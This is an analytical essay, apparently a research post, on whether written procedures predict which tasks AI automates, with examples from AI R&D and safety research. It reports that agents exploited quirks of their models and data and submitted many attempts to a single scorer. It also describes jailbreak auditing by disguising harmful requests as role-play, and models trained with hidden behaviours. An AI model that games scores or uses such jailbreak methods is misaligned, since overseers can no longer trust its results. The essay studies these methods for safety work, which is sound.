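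The agents failed at the publishing task because they had trouble using a screen. Epoch AI cites a finding that METR's time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which would reduce a five-hour horizon to between three and eight minutes. Codification and the five-hour horizon would both have wrongly predicted success on this task, while the horizon for visual computer use would have correctly predicted failure.

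This failure should not count as a false positive yet, because a forecast about codified work would normally allow several years. Agents have also become far better at the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. That index does not test moving text between websites, so repeating the trial with a current agent would give the best evidence about publishing.

Direct trials catch practical obstacles that benchmarks leave out, but they are small and subjective. Epoch AI's trials covered three tasks, with 30 to 60 minutes of effort on each, and one person decided whether the results were good enough to use. Like benchmarks, trials show what AI can do when they are run, so they give early warning only if someone repeats them.

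### A test with 100 tasks

A fair test of codification would list tasks at the start, record which are codified, and wait. Suppose a researcher lists 100 office tasks, of which 50 have a written procedure. Three years later, companies have automated 30 of the 100. She calculates three figures:

- The *hit rate* is the share of automated tasks that were codified.
- The *false-positive rate* is the share of tasks still done by people that were codified.
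- The *gain over the base rate* is the share of codified tasks that companies automated, minus the share of all tasks that they automated.

She then repeats the calculation for the 40 tasks whose results are cheap to check. All the numbers are invented.

| | All 100 tasks | The 40 checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Codified, automated | 21 | 20 |
| Codified, not automated | 29 | 10 |
| Not codified, automated | 9 | 6 |
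| Not codified, not automated | 41 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 21/30 = 70% | 20/26 = 77% |
| False-positive rate | 29/70 = 41% | 10/14 = 71% |
| Share of codified tasks automated | 21/50 = 42% | 20/30 = 67% |
| Base rate | 30/100 = 30% | 26/40 = 65% |
| Gain over the base rate | 12 points | 2 points |

Codification seems to predict automation across all 100 tasks, with codified tasks having a 42% chance of automation, compared with 18% for uncodified ones. Among checkable tasks, that difference nearly disappears. Codified tasks were more likely to be checkable, and companies automated checkable tasks at similar rates whether or not they were codified.

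The hit rate alone would not show this. It rises from 70% to 77%, but only because most checkable tasks are codified, including most of those that people still do. Checkability is the better predictor in this example. Companies automated 26 of the 40 checkable tasks, which is 35 points above the base rate, with a false-positive rate of 20%.

A real study would need many more tasks. Only ten of the checkable tasks here are uncodified, and companies have automated six of them. If they had automated seven, the automation rate would have been slightly lower for codified tasks than for uncodified ones.

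Comparing only checkable tasks can also hide a real effect of codification. At the boot shop, refunds became easy to check because somebody wrote a refund policy. If that is common, codification leads to automation by making work checkable, and the comparison removes the effect the researcher is looking for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have the same difficulty with education, which could be a rival explanation for their results or the route by which AI affects a job. For codification, it would help to record whether each task was already easy to check before anyone wrote its procedure down.

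## Are the codified parts of AI research the parts AI now does?

AI companies can use their own models before anyone else can, so their research should be an early test of whether AI takes over documented work first. *AI R&D* is the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. It includes routine work, such as keeping a computer cluster running, and work that nobody has reduced to rules, such as deciding which idea deserves next month's computing budget. The companies keep most of the evidence secret, but the history of one task, judging whether a model's answer is good, is fairly public.

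### Judging a model's answers

To train a chatbot, developers need many judgments about which of its answers are better. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, about 40 contractors ranked the model's answers using guidelines that OpenAI's researchers had written. OpenAI then trained a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those rankings. The reward model scored the chatbot's answers to other requests during further training.

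This looks like the predicted sequence of codifying, outsourcing and automating, but the steps came too close together to give a forecaster much warning. The reward model also learned only from the contractors' rankings, not from the guidelines themselves. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the guidelines probably left much to their judgment.

Anthropic outsourced the work before codifying it. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant*, from April 2022, contract workers compared pairs of answers, and the company mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. That December, *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) replaced their judgments about harm with a model's. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, and the method then had two stages:

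1. A model answers a harmful request, criticizes its own answer in the light of one principle, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers.
2. A model reads a principle and two answers, and picks the answer that fits the principle better. Its choices, instead of a contractor's, train the reward model.

People still supplied the judgments about helpfulness. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) cites this work as an early case of AI contributing directly to AI research. The written principles helped cause the automation but were not a leading indicator of it, because Anthropic wrote them for the model to apply.

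By 2025 developers were writing much more detailed standards, called *rubrics*, for models to grade with. A rubric for the boot shop's replies to customers might give 5 points for stating the right refund and 3 for explaining when it will arrive, and subtract 4 for promising something the policy does not allow. A reply that gets the refund right, leaves out the date and promises too much earns 1 of 8 possible points, or 12.5%. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical conversations, uses this method. A group of 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and a GPT model checks each answer against the criteria for that conversation.

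| Project | Who wrote the standard | Who or what applied it |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | OpenAI's researchers | Contractors, then a reward model trained on their rankings |
| Anthropic's assistant, April 2022 | Mostly nobody | Contract workers, then a reward model trained on their choices |
| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | Anthropic's researchers | A language model |
| HealthBench, 2025 | Doctors | A language model |

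As the theory predicts, outsourcing came before AI models that judge from written standards. But codification came before the models only at OpenAI. In the later projects, people wrote the standard because a model was going to apply it, much as Comrie's staff at the *Nautical Almanac* wrote fuller instructions once they had machines. Like de Prony's algebraicists, the doctors write the steps and leave the repetitive work to others.

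The cases that people still judge give some support to codification as an indicator of what AI will automate. Mazeika and colleagues went back to human judges for the Remote Labor Index when their checklists failed. Clients had long outsourced that work, but outsourcing was a worse indicator than the failure of the checklists because it would have wrongly suggested that a model could take over the judging.

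### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

Judging answers is one of many tasks in AI research, and a forecaster needs a list of the others. The O\*NET database is too coarse to provide one. Its closest match to an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", and the first task it lists for them, analyzing problems and developing solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers almost everything the job involves.

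Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) proposes a finer list of more than sixty tasks, which Denain, Kwon and Ho compiled from earlier literature and their own brainstorming. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry, gives the six categories as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each has subcategories, and those under "Run" cover monitoring training runs, keeping large computer clusters healthy, and keeping the customer-facing service stable.

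Every task has a rating for how much current AI automates it:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | AI adds nothing |
| 1 | AI is occasionally convenient, as for looking something up |
| 2 | AI speeds up parts of the task, and a person does most of it |
| 3 | AI does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | AI does most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises and approves |
| 5 | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

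The ratings are the three authors' opinions, and Epoch AI published them in a newsletter it describes as informal. The authors call the scale quite subjective. For example, a lab where engineers read every line of AI-written code might deserve a 3 for coding, while one where they only approve the result might deserve a 4. An outsider would struggle to tell which kind of lab is typical.

The share of tasks that AI has automated also depends on how finely the tasks are divided. Suppose the list has 60 tasks and AI leads 12 of them, or 20%. Dividing one of those 12 into five smaller tasks would raise AI's share to 16 of 64, or 25%, without any change in the AI. Denain and colleagues split a task whenever they thought its parts would plausibly be automated at very different times. That is sensible for tracking progress, but it builds their expectations about automation into the list.

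Some tasks might disappear without anyone automating them. For example, researchers write memos to summarize experiments for their colleagues, but AI systems may share their findings in other ways. A forecaster would have to decide in advance whether a codified task that nobody does any more counts as a correct prediction or a false positive.

### Seven tasks, scored as an illustration

The activities below come from Epoch AI's post. The scores, from 0 to 2, are rough guesses that only illustrate how a comparison would work. A task scores 2 for procedure if a newcomer could do it acceptably from written instructions, 2 for checking if its result can be judged reliably with little effort, and 2 for delegation if a lab would readily give it to a junior employee or a contractor.

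| Task | Written procedure | Checkable result | Delegation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a computer cluster healthy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Writing code for an experiment | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Keeping the customers' service stable | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Monitoring a training run | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Writing a memo of the main findings | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Deciding whether to scale up a training recipe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
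| Deciding which experiment to run next | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If codification predicts automation, more codified tasks should have higher ratings from Epoch AI. But agreement between the codification scores and these ratings would be weak evidence, because the same impression of a task can shape both. Test results and usage records are a better check, though they cover only some of the tasks.

Writing code fits the prediction, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's merged code. Monitoring training runs and serving models to customers fit it less well. Serving scores higher for codification in the table, but OpenAI's agents passed most checks on training runs and failed most complex coding tasks for inference, which is part of serving. The two tests may have differed in difficulty, and inference coding is only loosely related to keeping a service stable, so these results are at most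 weak evidence against codification as a predictor.

The scores can easily be wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring a large training run as particularly tricky work that depends on rules of thumb and improvised interventions. Someone relying on that description might score the task's written procedure at 0, while someone at a lab with a thick manual for such runs might give it a 2. That difference would move the task a place or two in the ranking, which is enough to change the conclusion from a sample of seven.

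### Research procedures written for agents

Researchers have also begun writing down how to do research so that AI agents can do it. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, released a small project called *autoresearch*. A person writes instructions for an agent in an ordinary text file. The agent changes the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The agent keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it if not, then tries another. It can run about 100 experiments in a night.

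The instructions explain how to run a fair test and what counts as success, but they do not list changes worth trying. Like the tests in software projects, they codify the standard for the result but not the method. The agent can manage with so little guidance because a failed attempt takes only five minutes.

Social science rarely has a score like that, and the procedures for it are much longer. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* describes scholar-skill, a set of 26 skills that take an agent from a vague idea to a paper ready for submission. The process has 18 phases and 53 quality checks, and at five points the system must stop if the work falls short. For instance, before drafting, the agent must list references it has confirmed in the researcher's own library, and it may cite only those, because models invent references when they rely on memory.

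The paper argues that every stage of research includes both codifiable and tacit work. Treating design as human work and analysis as AI work would therefore be a mistake. The table groups some of the paper's examples by stage.

| Stage | Codifiable part | Tacit part |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the literature | Searching databases and grouping the findings | Knowing which findings specialists believe |
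| Analysis | Writing code for a statistical method | Deciding whether the method's assumptions hold for these data |
| Submission | Formatting the paper for a journal | Sensing whether an editor will like the approach |

The share of work AI does can be a misleading measure of automation. If a lab reports that AI does 70% of its data analysis, the remaining 30% might still contain nearly all the decisions that determine whether the analysis is right.

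The Scholar-skill paper rates formulating a research question as hard to codify, yet one of the 26 skills is a written procedure for doing it. The skill clarifies the puzzle, generates several angles, checks the literature and has five AI reviewers criticize the candidate questions. The researcher still has to recognize the good one, which is the hardest part and isn't in the file. A forecaster who counted skill files would nevertheless classify the task as codified.

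The claim that AI has no access to tacit knowledge is harder to accept. The call-center assistant that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied picked up unwritten habits of the best human agents. A model might learn an editor's taste in the same way if a journal released thousands of accepted and rejected papers. The paper offers a framework based on one system and does not test which tasks AI agents do well, so its ratings of which tasks to delegate are closer to advice than to evidence.

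### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside account of automation at an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

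The estimate comes from an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. METR says that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

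METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old pace without it. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

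None of this shows that AI took over the codified parts of the research first. "Well-specified" describes the benchmark tasks used to measure the finished models, not the work AI did to produce those models. METR published no separate figures for the stages of training, and it reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

One finding is that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". One would expect this if those parts were the least codified. But they may also be the slowest to check and the most expensive to get wrong, and either would give a lab reason to keep people in charge.

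A doubling of the pace is compatible with AI doing nothing except codified work. A simple formula shows why:

speedup = 1 / (1 − *p* + *p* / *s*)

where *p* is the share of a team's time that codified tasks used to take, and *s* is how many times faster AI makes them. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. If codified tasks took 55% of the team's time and became eight times as fast, the speedup would be 1 / (0.45 + 0.55 / 8), or about 1.9. (The share of 55% is invented, and the amount of code is a poor measure of speed. The formula also ignores any wait for computing power.)

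Even if AI did the codified tasks instantly, the team would be only about 2.2 times as fast (1 / 0.45), because people would still need just as long for everything else. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that AI could do almost every task in a lab without speeding up progress much if one human task, such as setting the direction of research, held up the rest. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the share of tasks automated.

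Whether AI takes the codified tasks first matters for forecasts based on the share of research it leads. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the company's figure in September. "Leads" is a rating of 4 on Epoch AI's scale, though Anthropic may not mean exactly the same thing by it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes near full automation by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the first ones. If AI has been taking the codified tasks first, that share should grow more slowly as they run out, unless better models make up for it.

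### What the proposed measures would record

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen measures of how far AI R&D automation has gone and how it affects progress and human oversight. None would record when a lab wrote down how to do a task, though a few come close.

| Measure | What it records | Relation to codification |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | How well AI writes research code or replicates papers | Favors tasks with clear instructions and checkable results |
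| Researchers' time | Hours spent on coding, meetings, directing AI and so on | Could include time spent writing procedures, if somebody added that category |
| Defects in AI's work | Share of AI-written code or analysis with errors | Requires a written standard for what counts as a defect |
| Permission lists | What AI may do, and which actions need approval | Codifies who may act, but not how to do the task |
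| Headcount, use of computing power, and computing's share of spending | Staff and money | None |

Permission lists are the most promising. If a lab dated each entry, an outsider could see when it first allowed AI to start a training run without asking for approval. But the list would record delegation as it happened, so it would be a coincident indicator of automation rather than a leading one. Chan and colleagues also warn that the written rule may differ from what people do, for example if approval becomes a formality.

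Computing's share of research spending is hard to interpret because it can rise without AI doing any more of the research. Suppose a lab spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff and everything else, so computing's share is 60%. If the lab doubles its computing spending to train a larger model and changes nothing else, the share rises to 1,200 / 1,600, or 75%.

Staff surveys are easy to run and could include direct questions about codification, such as whether a new colleague could do the task from written instructions. But the answers may not be reliable. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

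In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has begun publishing some figures on how much of its AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Like most of Chan and colleagues' measures, these describe automation that has already happened. Outside checks can come even later. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

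A dated record of the procedures that labs write for people, unlike the files behind autoresearch and scholar-skill, could in principle give earlier notice.

### Will research judgment stay tacit?

Experts disagree about how far this automation will go. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes some observers who expect fully automated AI research and others who see AI as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Much of the disagreement is about what researchers call taste, the judgment of which questions matter and which ideas will work.

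One argument that judgment will stay tacit is that people acquire it through experience. In *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming*, the sociologist Zhang imagines a paper on residential segregation. An agent can produce a competent research plan, but it would lack a researcher's sense of whether the leading scholars find the angle interesting or tired, which comes from years of conferences and rejected papers. Zhang also doubts that a model could have produced Mark Granovetter's 1973 argument about the strength of weak ties, which did not follow from the existing research on social networks.

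Another reason to expect slow progress in AI research is that the most important decisions concern training runs that take months to plan, and a lab makes few of these decisions. A model trained on their outcomes would have very few examples, and the lab would seldom know how the alternatives would have turned out.

One reply is that models can learn judgment from the results of smaller experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025), which Chan and colleagues cite, tested whether models could tell which of two competing ideas from published papers had performed better on benchmarks. Leading models did no better than chance. A model trained on 6,000 such pairs and able to search for related papers was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts.

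Nobody wrote down rules for recognizing a good idea, so this result is evidence against the view that codification has to come first. It also suggests that the experts' tacit judgment was less valuable than one might assume, at least for choosing between two short descriptions. But choosing between ideas is easier than inventing them. People had already proposed and tested both ideas, and papers mostly report ideas that worked to some degree. Zhang cites a 2024 study in which reviewers rated models' research ideas as more novel than experts' ideas but less feasible.

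The other reply is that a lab can do without good judgment if it can run enough quick experiments. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works, but only one in fifty of an agent's. If each test takes five minutes, an agent that runs 100 tests in a night will average two successes and has an 87% chance of at least one. If each test is instead a $10 million training run, the agent would spend about $500 million per success and the researcher about $50 million. Judgment is therefore worth most where experiments are expensive, and a model also has the fewest results to learn from there.

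Quick experiments can also give the wrong answer. If 5% of useless changes appear to help by chance, a night of 100 tests will produce about five false discoveries alongside the two real ones. A person or an AI then has to repeat the tests to tell them apart, which takes little time when each test lasts five minutes.

A harder problem is that an idea's value can depend on the size of the model. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In small experiments, the transformer used computing power 6.3 times as efficiently as the LSTM. With thirty times as much computation, the advantage grew to 26 times. An agent that ranked ideas by five-minute tests could underrate this kind of improvement, and the lab would still have to decide which small results justified an expensive run.

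## Is safety research being codified and automated in the same way?

AI safety researchers look for ways that AI systems could cause harm and try to prevent that harm. Much of their work is *alignment* research, which aims to make a system pursue what its developers intend. AI has already taken over some of this work, mostly the parts whose results software can score. People often wrote the procedures for this work in order to hand it over to AI, so those documents would have given a forecaster little warning.

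The table roughly sorts six kinds of safety research by how fully people have documented the work and how easy the results are to check.

| Work | What people have written down | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Running evaluations, which are tests of a model's behavior or abilities | Nearly everything, including the questions and scoring rules | Easily, by running them again |
| Building evaluations | The steps, but rarely what makes a test meaningful | Partly, by comparing scores with human ratings |
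| Searching for harmful behavior | Starting instructions and a scoring guide | Easily if the search finds something, hardly at all if it does not |
| Labeling a network's internal features | The steps and several numerical tests | Cheaply, though the tests can miss what a feature does |
| Training models with known flaws, for study | Training recipes | Easily for whether the flaw is present, but not for whether it resembles a natural one |
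| Conceptual work on what alignment requires | Arguments and definitions | Mostly by more argument |

### Automating a procedure or the research itself

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn (2025) distinguishes two kinds of automation. In *pipeline automation*, AI carries out a procedure that people designed, with small adjustments for each case, as when an agent at the boot shop applies the refund script. In *research automation*, AI also decides what to investigate and comes up with new ideas, as when an agent works out why so many customers return their boots.

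Hobbhahn's forecast for pipelines relies on codification. Hobbhahn expects the timing of pipelines to vary between fields because people have developed much more sophisticated procedures in some than in others. Hobbhahn writes that building evaluations seems easier to formalize than AI research in general, so AI might do it at least one generation of models earlier. The forecast for research automation is about how long AI can work alone, from well-defined 30-minute projects to loosely defined ones lasting months.

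### Building a test from a written description

Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, automated the building of evaluations. A researcher starts by describing a behavior in writing, for example that a model promises customers refunds which the shop's policy forbids. AI models then do the rest in four stages:

1. One agent reads the description, with any sample conversations, and writes a fuller account of the behavior.
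2. It invents scenarios that might bring the behavior out, including the customer, the shop's policy and the tools available to the model.
3. An agent plays the customer and simulates the tools while the tested model responds. It stops when the behavior appears or the conversation reaches a set length.
4. A judge model scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared, and another model writes a report on the whole set.

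If 12 of 100 conversations score 7 or more, the model's rate for that behavior is 12%. Gupta and colleagues built tests for four behaviors and ran them on 16 models in a few days.

Bloom's developers checked its judge by scoring 40 conversations by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, although they had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. They also gave models hidden instructions to behave in ten odd ways and compared them with ordinary models. Bloom clearly separated the two for nine of the ten behaviors. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often.

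Adding sample conversations made no noticeable difference, so a good written description was enough for these behaviors. But the result also depends on which model plays the user. One of the odd behaviors raised the average score by only about one point when GPT-5 played the user, compared with about six when other models did. Two laboratories could therefore start from the same description and report very different rates.

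### Searching for behavior nobody has described

Bloom measures a behavior the researcher has already chosen. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in 2025, searches more broadly. A researcher writes a short instruction, and an auditing agent turns it into conversations with simulated users and tools. The agent can rewind a conversation and try another approach. A judge then scores and summarizes what the tested model did, and the researcher can read the worst examples.

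*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, includes a set of instructions for testing for jailbreaks, which are requests phrased to get around a model's safeguards. The auditor must take a clearly harmful request and disguise it in a new way, such as a role-play. The judge scores the worst moment in the conversation, giving 1 for a clear refusal and 8 to 10 for concrete help.

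AI can take over the search for harmful answers long before anyone can rely on it to show that a model is safe. A person can confirm a harmful answer by reading it, but a thousand harmless conversations are much harder to interpret, because the auditor may not have thought of the scenario that would produce a harmful one.

### Labeling what is inside a network

Interpretability researchers try to understand a model by studying its internal activity. One common tool, a *sparse autoencoder*, breaks that activity into many separate features, each active for only some inputs. According to *DECODE* (2026), a typical set has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, too many for people to inspect. Researchers therefore have language models label the features.

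Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, replaced the usual single attempt at a label with a loop:

1. A model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label.
2. An agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and 12 similar ones that should not.
3. It runs them through the network and scores the label on seven measures, such as how well it predicts which texts activate the feature.
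4. It looks at the weakest scores, revises the label and tries again, for up to four rounds in the main experiment.
5. If quite different labels do about equally well, it reports that the feature has several meanings.

One feature's first label described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The loop found that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

A revised label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original label was ranked against up to four revised ones, and with four, a random ranking would put a revised label first 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence than these percentages that the loop can correct a mistake.

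By default, the ranking also does not test how changing a feature affects the model's output. *From Input to Output* (2026) labeled both what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. For most features where both labels were reliable, the two did not match. A label can therefore score well and still mislead someone trying to use the feature to control the model.

Hobbhahn describes work in this field as "figure out hard conceptual question, then quickly automate it". If that is typical, a written procedure appears only shortly before the work is automated, and progress on the conceptual question would be a better early sign.

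Training models to have known flaws is harder to turn into a pipeline. Researchers can check that the flaw they planted is there, and such models are useful for testing tools like Bloom. But the purpose is usually to learn how flaws arise and how they respond to attempts to fix them. Hobbhahn expects pipelines to make little difference to this work for now, because it is done to produce insight.

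### Scores, experiments and arguments

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) sorts research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" work, which has a clear score to improve, is the easiest to automate. Next is ordinary empirical science, in which researchers must also judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. They often disagree, but further experiments can settle many of the disagreements. Conceptual research is the hardest to automate because people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. Carlsmith's examples outside AI include philosophy and some political debates, where disagreements can last for centuries.

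Some alignment research can be a matter of improving a score, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users. Some is empirical science, such as finding out why the model flatters them. Some is largely conceptual, such as deciding what would count as adequate evidence that a much more capable model is safe.

Carlsmith groups research by how easily it can be checked, and written procedures play almost no part in the grouping. Philosophy is in the hardest group despite its enormous written record. A question can also move to an easier group. Some hypotheses about AI systems deceiving their developers, for example, were purely theoretical until models became capable enough for researchers to test them.

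Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of conceptual work need not block progress, because automated empirical researchers could test ways of supervising AI on questions that people find hard to judge. Conceptual research might then become easier to hand over to AI, depending on whether supervision methods that work on questions with known answers also work on questions whose answers are unknown.

### Nine copies of Claude and one score

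A year later, Anthropic tried automating a problem that Carlsmith had listed as one that could have a score. In *weak-to-strong supervision*, a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (*m* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

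where *w* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *c* is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and *m* is its accuracy after training with the method under test. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 80%. A method that gets it to 75% has recovered 15 of 20 points, or 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and a combined 800 hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

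The setup of the comparison favors the agents. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, they spent a total of about 112 hours. They were also tuning old methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could submit as many answers as they liked to the server that scored them, so their score of 0.97 is partly the result of picking the best of many attempts on the same test.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports how the two best methods performed on new tasks. The first scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse.

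One of the agents' methods failed to transfer to a production model. On Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's training system, it produced a gain of half a point, which could have been noise. The summary describes this method as the agents' most effective, but according to the technical report it had scored 0.78, well below the record. The failure is therefore weak evidence about the best method, and Wen and colleagues suspect that they set up the trial poorly. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

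Anthropic calls the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has a single objective measure of success. The models were also small enough to train in under two hours, so a bad idea cost little. Nobody had written down a method for solving it. In early trials, agents who had to follow a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents with no set procedure, because they could not stop to test a doubtful assumption cheaply. Vague suggestions about where to start helped, while a prepared list of specific ideas led to much worse results. (Wen and colleagues did not repeat the tests of fixed procedures and prepared ideas at full scale.)

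This agrees with the evidence from coding. People had to codify the problem and the scoring, but writing out the method hindered the agents.

### Ten failures that already had benchmarks

In the August 2026 study that used the jailbreak instructions, Chen and colleagues gave agents a wider set of ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. They scored each on three to five benchmarks. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, training a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt.

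The agents had to raise the *geometric mean* of the improvements. If a method closes 80% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 20% on another, the ordinary average is 50%, but the geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. If it closes 80% of one gap and none of the other, the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still helped on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their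 ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts. An hour of an agent's work cost about $4, compared with $150 for a researcher's.

Published know-how seems to have helped the agents. Before they started, other agents surveyed the literature and wrote a short recipe for each method they found. For flattery, 98% of the methods the agents proposed were variants of one published technique. Without the survey, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%, though Chen and colleagues ran each setup only once. Starting the agents from a safety researcher's written idea made no clear difference, so they may have needed the field's general knowledge but not an additional suggestion.

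Before each training run, an agent also had to write a short paper explaining its method, so that people could understand what it had tried. A count of written methods in alignment research would have included 1,601 new ones, all written by AI.

### Which fields do forecasters expect to go first?

Two forum forecasts from 2026 rank fields of AI research by how soon AI will automate or greatly speed them up. The first, from January, compares five safety fields with five fields of capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able. It scores each field from 1 to 10 on seven factors, including feedback quality, data availability, economic incentive, and how far progress depends on engineering rather than new insight. It predicts that most of the capabilities fields will become ten times as fast before safety research does. Within safety, it ranks tests for dangerous capabilities near the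 front and alignment theory last.

The second forecast mainly covers safety and uses only two factors, feedback and the incentive for AI companies. It ranks methods for supervising highly capable AI first, interpretability second, building evaluations sixth, and the mathematical theory of agents last.

The two forecasts disagree less about evaluations than they seem to, because they are partly about different tests. The January forecast is about tests of whether a model can do something dangerous, which take a lot of engineering. The second includes tests of a model's values, and its emphasis is on how hard it is to invent a good test. A forecaster who treats "evaluations" as a single task could agree with either.

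Both forecasts depend mainly on incentives and on how easily the work can be checked. Codification appears in the January forecast as the amount of data, and in its advice that researchers write more project proposals and publish failed experiments, but it has almost no role in the second forecast. Hobbhahn's expectation about pipelines is closer to a forecast based on codification.

None of these predictions has had a fair test. The January scores came from about a week of one person's work, and the result depends on how much weight each factor gets. The second forecast ranks supervision first, even though interpretability has a higher combined score, because the author thinks better supervision would help automate everything else. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment fits that ranking, but the author already knew about the experiment when making the forecast.

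### When the score improves but the question stays open

A forecast that AI will "automate research on deception" could come true while leaving it largely unclear whether models still deceive people. Chen and colleagues' results show how much this depends on the measure. The improvement did not generalize when agents optimized a single benchmark, but when they optimized several different ones, it generalized to other tests, including Petri's conversations, which were not part of the score. Together, the benchmarks were therefore measuring something real.

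Their check for side effects was less successful. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on a test of general ability fell entirely below the original model's. One test used 200 prompts to measure instruction following. For a model that passes 75% of them, the interval extends about six points either way, so the score can fall by about 12 points before the two intervals separate. Scores on this test fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, yet every method passed the check.

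Anthropic's summary nevertheless describes the fixes as improving the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". Each fall could be noise, but ten falls out of ten are hard to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out only a collapse. An automated system had applied the written rule correctly, but this did not settle whether the models got worse at following instructions.

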